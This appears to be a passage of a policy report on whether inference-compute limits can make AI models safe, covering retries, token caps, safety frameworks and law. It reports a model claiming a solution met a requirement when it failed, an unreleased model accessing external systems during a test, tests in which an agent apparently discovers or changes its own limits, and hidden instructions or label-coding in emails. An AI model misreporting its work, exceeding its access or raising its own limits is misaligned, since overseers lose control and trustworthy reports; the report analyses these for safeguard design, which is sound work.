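A user can also spend extra calls on starting again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. To keep that chance below 10%, an operator would have to stop the user after five attempts.

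Someone who can't tell which of the 100 answers are correct, and picks one at random, still has only a 2% chance of being right. A partly reliable check improves those odds. If it accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, it accepts on average 2 correct answers and about 5 wrong ones out of 100, so an accepted answer is right only 29% of the time. Software that either runs or crashes is easy to check, but a plan for a laboratory experiment may take months of work to test.

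Models don't always check their own work well. In one Terminal-Bench DNA-design task, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at its highest effort that its solution met a numerical requirement, but the solution failed the benchmark's test for it. Sun and colleagues got better results by starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if the solution failed an outside check. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%. They note that many deployments have no such check.

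The assumption of independence matters just as much. A 2% success rate across many tasks could mean that every task succeeds one time in fifty, or that the model always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the rest. In the second case, 100 attempts are no better than one. Real results are somewhere between these extremes, and the position depends on the model. Sun and colleagues used existing runs on 113 long software tasks to estimate what two attempts would achieve:

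| Model | Two attempts at low effort | Low, then extra-high | Two attempts at extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | 57.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 76.8% | 79.9% |

If Luna were restricted to low effort, a second attempt would achieve very little on these tasks. Sol, the largest of the three, would still succeed three-quarters as often at low effort as it does at extra-high effort.

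### What each limit would have to observe

A limit can bound only the usage that its operator can see and add up.

| Usage to limit | Existing example | What the operator has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| One call | Maximum output | Tokens in that call |
| One task | Session budget | Which calls and subagents belong to the task |
| One customer | Monthly spending cap | Which accounts belong to the same person or organization |
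| One person across several providers | None of the limits above | Identity and usage at every provider |
| A downloaded model | Whatever limit the person running it chooses | Use of the hardware it runs on |

Task budgets actually apply to a session, which is easier to define than a task. The software company Docker offers a budget for agents that also covers the work they delegate, but describes it as a limit for each session, "not a lifetime quota across sessions". When a customer of Anthropic sets up an agent to run repeatedly, the budget applies to each run separately. This is sensible for controlling costs, but to limit capability, the operator would have to recognize when several sessions serve the same goal, and a programmer who works on one project for months has ordinary reasons to open a new session every day.

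A limit on a customer's total usage avoids the need to decide what counts as one task, but it is difficult to set low enough. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so a monthly cap would have to be below roughly $10 to prevent even one typical run. That is a fiftieth of Anthropic's lowest standard cap, and few businesses could do ordinary work under it.

Even a complete record of a person's usage at one company would not include their usage elsewhere. Customers can buy access to Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic, and competing developers sell models of similar ability. To limit one person's total use, all these companies would have to verify identities in the same way and share usage records, which would seriously reduce privacy for everyone who uses AI for harmless purposes.

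Downloadable models are outside any such system. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of 1 million tokens. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), developers anywhere may download the model and run it on their own machines. In November, the company released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes as the largest open model in the world. Whoever runs such a model also runs the software that counts its tokens, so *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) presents its reasoning budget as a convenience that users set for themselves.

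The remaining limit is hardware. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so most people will use it through a hosting company that can set its own limits. For an organization with suitable servers, the only limit on tokens is the time and electricity it is willing to use.

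## Inference limits in safety cases, company frameworks and law

A company that runs a model on its own servers could cite an inference limit as a reason to consider the model safe to release. It would put that reason into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. At its strongest, the argument from a limit has four premises:

1. The harmful task needs more computation from the model than the limit allows, whatever method the user chooses.
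2. The limit covers everything the user can get from the model, across calls, sessions and accounts.
3. Nobody can raise the limit without a new safety assessment.
4. The model and its architecture stay the same.

If all four are true, no user can get the model to complete the task, even by tricking it into cooperating. The argument therefore appeals to anyone who doubts that training can make a model refuse reliably.

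### How much computation a harmful task needs

Nobody has proved that finding a software flaw or planning an attack takes some minimum amount of computation, so the evidence has to come from tests. On The Last Ones, AISI's long cyber exercise, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. A safety case for capping each user's total at 3 million could not rely on that tenfold margin alone, because AISI got the figure with particular models and software, and it covers the whole exercise, about 20 hours of expert work. A skilled attacker may need help with only one hour of it. The safety case has to show that even the part an attacker needs help with would exceed the cap, and the size of that part varies between users.

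Some harmful requests take little reasoning to answer. A model that learned a dangerous fact in training can recall it in a few forward passes, and 300 tokens are enough to explain where an amateur's procedure goes wrong. An inference cap low enough to prevent such answers would also prevent most of the useful ones.

Google tested whether its model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in Deep Think, a mode that uses far more computation on each answer. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model gave accurate and actionable information, but its instructions for critical stages were not complete enough. The extra reasoning hadn't filled those gaps, so a shortage of reasoning probably wasn't what kept the model below the company's danger threshold. A cap on reasoning would also have left the accurate information available.

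A limit may still be worth having if it makes misuse slower or more expensive. For someone sending fraudulent messages to a million people, doubling the cost of each message could make the scheme unprofitable. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a technical report for the AI governance research organization GovAI, considers the opposite case of someone who steals a model to get help with a chemical or biological weapon. That person needs good answers to only a few questions and can afford a lot of inference on each.

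The delay an inference cap causes may be worth more than the cost it imposes. A twentyfold cut in the total budget holds back cyber ability by about 13 months, according to the earlier estimate from AISI's figures. That gives defenders time to repair software, but only if attackers can't use an equally good model without the cap.

### Keeping the limit and the model fixed

The limits on commercial models today apply to a single call, session or customer, and users can get around them by continuing the work in a new call or session, or by opening more accounts. Even a limit that covered all use would protect only while it stayed in place, and a developer can raise it by changing a setting.

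Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It reassesses a later version if it finds meaningful new capabilities or material gains in performance and believes these could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It looks for such gains on checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model, after a post-training run. Raising the token budget for the same weights involves no training run, so it wouldn't trigger that check.

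The company also keeps a safety buffer by setting an alert threshold far enough below each danger level that a model shouldn't reach that level before the next assessment. If a twentyfold larger inference budget adds as much capability as a year of progress, as AISI's cyber results suggest, raising that one setting could use up the whole buffer.

An agent might also raise its own limit if it can access the software that enforces that limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always passed three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently, including "max tokens" and "context size mod". The model card doesn't explain these two tests, but their names suggest that the agent had to discover or change limits on itself. An operator who relies on a limit should therefore enforce it on a machine that the agent can't access.

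Keeping the model and architecture fixed is the easiest premise to satisfy, because the developer controls both. But the safety case holds only until the next release, because a newer model may do much more within the same limit, as GPT-5.5 did on arithmetic without a chain of thought. Customers who can fine-tune a model can also break this premise between releases, for example by training it to reason in fewer tokens.

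### An email sorter and a general assistant

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customers' emails into eight categories. Software gives the model one email of up to 1,000 tokens, takes a single label from the model's output and files the email for an employee to read. No label becomes part of a later input.

The argument from a limit works well here. The model produces each label in one forward pass, so the one-pass ceiling applies, and nobody outside the company can add steps. Instructions hidden in a customer's email could change only that email's label. Even if a customer could see the labels and make the model use them as a code, each label would carry only 3 bits. Spelling out a 1,000-token text at 17 bits per token would take about 5,700 emails, and the company would probably notice.

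Most of this safety comes from how small the output is and where it goes. Even a model that reasoned for an hour in secret could return only one of eight labels. The inference limit also does not prevent wrong labels, because a model can file a report of a dangerous product under "advertising" in a single pass.

It matters that the labels aren't used as input to anything else. If software put each label into the next prompt, a thousand calls would form a chain of a thousand serial steps. The chain would have very little memory, since one label chosen from eight can't record which of its 60 orientations the twelve-sided die is in, though two labels per step could.

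Now suppose the company offers a general assistant with a cap of 4,000 tokens per call. A task that needs 3 million tokens of output takes 750 calls, which ordinary agent software can make unattended. At the price of Opus 5.5, the output costs $60, plus whatever the company charges for rereading earlier work. The argument fails however many tokens the task needs, because its premise that the cap covers all use is false: the cap limits each call but not the total. A total budget would repair that premise, but the company would then have to show that no harmful task fits within the budget, for an assistant that answers questions on every subject, and show it again for the next model.

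### Noam Brown and the Deep Think release

In February 2026 Google released an upgraded Deep Think with much higher benchmark scores but at first no safety results, which critics asked for. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026), Google said the upgrade didn't fall under its framework's requirements, but that it had run extra safety tests anyway and would share them.

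Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were missing the real problem. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that AI companies and safety organizations must adapt to a world where "intelligence is a function of inference compute". He said that anyone willing to build a scaffold, the software that organizes a model's calls, could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered. He noted that most safety frameworks dated from around 2023, before extra inference helped much, whereas GPT-5.2 now did far better on the hardest tests at its highest effort setting than at its lowest.

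He proposed measuring what a model can do with a very good scaffold and, for example, $1,000 of inference. If companies did that for every model, a release like Deep Think would change little about safety, because the earlier tests would already have covered it. At AISI's costs, $1,000 would pay for at least 16 cyber runs of 50 million tokens each, but a government could spend far more. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Brown proposed reporting whole curves of performance against compute and updating companies' frameworks to account for realistic heavy use. A curve at least shows whether the score was still rising at the highest spending tested.

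The Deep Think upgrade turned out to be a weaker example than it first seemed, because it ran on a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, allow a rough separation of the two causes:

| System | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% |
| First Deep Think preview, based on Gemini 3 | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| Upgraded Deep Think | 84.6% |

The new model accounts for 46 points and Deep Think for another 7.5. The preview fits Brown's argument better. It gained 14 points over Gemini 3 Pro by spending about 100 times as much, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* (2025).

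Google reports a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro that focused on Deep Think, the model's more expensive mode. The model stayed below the alert thresholds for weapons, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. In cybersecurity it crossed the alert threshold, as its predecessor had, but did not reach the danger level. Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode in cybersecurity once Google accounted for the cost of inference, and it showed no sign of greater ability even with heavy inference.

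This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that cyber scores keep rising with the token budget. The results may differ because the agents used the tokens differently. AISI let its agents take many more turns and read the results after each one, whereas Deep Think puts more computation into each answer. A developer who tests only one way of using a large budget can miss another that raises scores.

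Mowshowitz agreed with part of Brown's argument. If Google's scaffold was no better than what anyone could already build, the company should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with such a scaffold when it first released the model. If the scaffold was better, it needed its own tests. But he added that much of the effort in using a lot of inference goes into working out how to do it. A product that turns $1,000 into $1,000 worth of useful reasoning therefore helps people who could not have built the scaffold themselves, including malicious ones. On this view, heavy inference needs a new assessment when it becomes easy to use, even if experts could already use it.

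Testing at high compute is also getting harder. Tillman expects dangerous-capability evaluations to get worse as models learn to keep improving with more compute than they used in training, because developers will not have seen how the models behave at those levels.

### What companies commit to test

Brown was right about when these frameworks began. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first to September 2023 and lists twelve developers that had published one by 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies have since revised their frameworks.

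In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google DeepMind says it seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its evaluations, so as to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model as well as the model alone. The passage gives no amount of compute. The company acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into testing, and concludes that evaluations must be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into drawing out those abilities than it does.

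If the company finds that a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, it treats the risk as acceptable without further safeguards. The amount of inference that testers allow can therefore determine whether a model needs extra safeguards. For example, a model might reach a capability level with 50 million tokens but not with 2 million.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. This is the right way to read a score from a test with limited inference compute, but testers still don't know how far the model's true capability might exceed that score.

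In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal compliance. It uses the compute thresholds in the law. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on those thresholds, so OpenAI can judge a model dangerous by what it does, however much compute went into training it. In September Astra became the first OpenAI model to be placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that the model, "with the right tools and access", can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The description doesn't specify a token budget or price for doing so.

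eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test.

### What the law counts

The main legal thresholds are based on the computation used to train a model and exclude what customers use after release. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), and developers of such models have additional duties. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same figure together with a revenue threshold.

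| Rule | Threshold | Treatment of inference |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ FLOP of training | Not counted in the threshold |
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to the Act's most advanced models | Developers must account for it, according to Ord |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ FLOP of training, plus revenue | Not counted in the threshold |
| US executive order (revoked) | $10^{26}$ FLOP of training | Not counted in the threshold |

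Inference during training counts toward the EU's total for training compute. If a developer has a model write a trillion tokens of practice solutions and trains on them, the total includes that computation, but it doesn't include the computation used when customers have the finished model write the same number of tokens.

Ord describes how a developer could end up below a threshold with a very capable system. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP might, with 10,000 times as much inference, perform like one trained with $10^{27}$. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that this would work, because gains from inference level off. The doubt is about whether a small model can use so many tokens, not about the exchange rate between training and inference. At 14 to 25 times as much inference for each tenfold reduction in training compute, a thousandfold reduction requires about 2,700 to 16,000 times as much inference,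 a range that includes Ord's figure.

Ord doesn't want to abandon thresholds, since the most capable systems will probably still need a lot of training and can also use extra inference. He considers a lower threshold, such as $10^{24}$ FLOP, for models trained to use heavy inference, but warns that this would make the rule less clear, and clarity is its main strength. Another option is to regulate models by what they can do with a large inference budget. The EU could do this under the existing Act, which lets its AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. California could not do so under SB 53. The state is still deciding how to implement that law, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect its decisions to affect AI governance well beyond California.

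In the EU, the main practical protection is the Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet the Act's requirements for the most advanced models. The Act's threshold for these models does not count inference. That matters less if developers must account for inference when they assess risk, but only for models already above the threshold.

*The Inference Gap*, a poster for ICML 2026 by Caparelli Piochi, uses DeepSeek's R1 as its main example. Training R1 took about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, yet the model matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

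### Declaring a budget and enforcing it

Caparelli Piochi proposes three additions to the EU's Code, none of which needs a research breakthrough:

- Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for one call, and back this up with signed specifications and logs.
- They would test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum.
- For high-risk uses they would keep full reasoning traces, which auditors could request.

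Testing at the deployed maximum would close the gap between what a developer tests and what it sells. Raising the limit would also become a reason to test again, as a safety argument based on that limit requires. But a per-call maximum is the wrong figure for agents, which can keep improving over many capped calls, as they did in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues. Caparelli Piochi's own example is a cyber agent that looks harmless in a single call and becomes dangerous over many calls with tools. The declaration would have to cover the total budget for a job, and developers would have to test at that budget.

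The poster also overstates the scale of inference when it goes from an agent making hundreds of calls to the claim that inference can far exceed training compute. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, or about 74 billion operations. At that rate, matching its training compute would take about 47 trillion tokens. A popular service can reach that total across all its users, but a job of a billion tokens uses only about 1/47,000 of the training compute.

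The proposal covers only providers that run the model themselves. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi asks developers to disclose the information in a model card, but a model card can't bind the people who download the weights.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, asks how well such measures would withstand people who want to evade them. He rates twenty mechanisms: six that monitor inference, seven that verify the records and seven that restrict use. Fifteen already have a commercial technical basis at a major provider. He then considers four roles that an adversary could have (developer, deployer, end user, or someone who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it) at three levels of capability. That makes twelve cases for each mechanism. These are the results for the mechanisms closest to a token limit:

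| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens per request | Deployable | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Counting reasoning and cached tokens | Deployable | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Identifying accounts and tracing requests | Deployable | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Rate limits | Deployable | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Running the model in secure hardware that certifies the computation | Near-term | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
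| Cryptographic proof of the computation | Needs research | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the mechanisms, giving the same rating for five and a rating one step more cautious for the other two.

Rate limits do comparatively well, but they restrict how fast someone uses tokens, not the total. End users can also spread their requests over many accounts. Ansari's approach separates attacks like this from cheating by the company that runs the model.

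Cheating by the deployer is harder to stop. A provider can misreport which model it runs or how many tokens it used, and the methods that would detect this are the furthest from practical use. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards that developers build into the model, but controls on the provider's platform can survive it. A token limit is one such control, so it survives fine-tuning as long as the model stays on the provider's servers.
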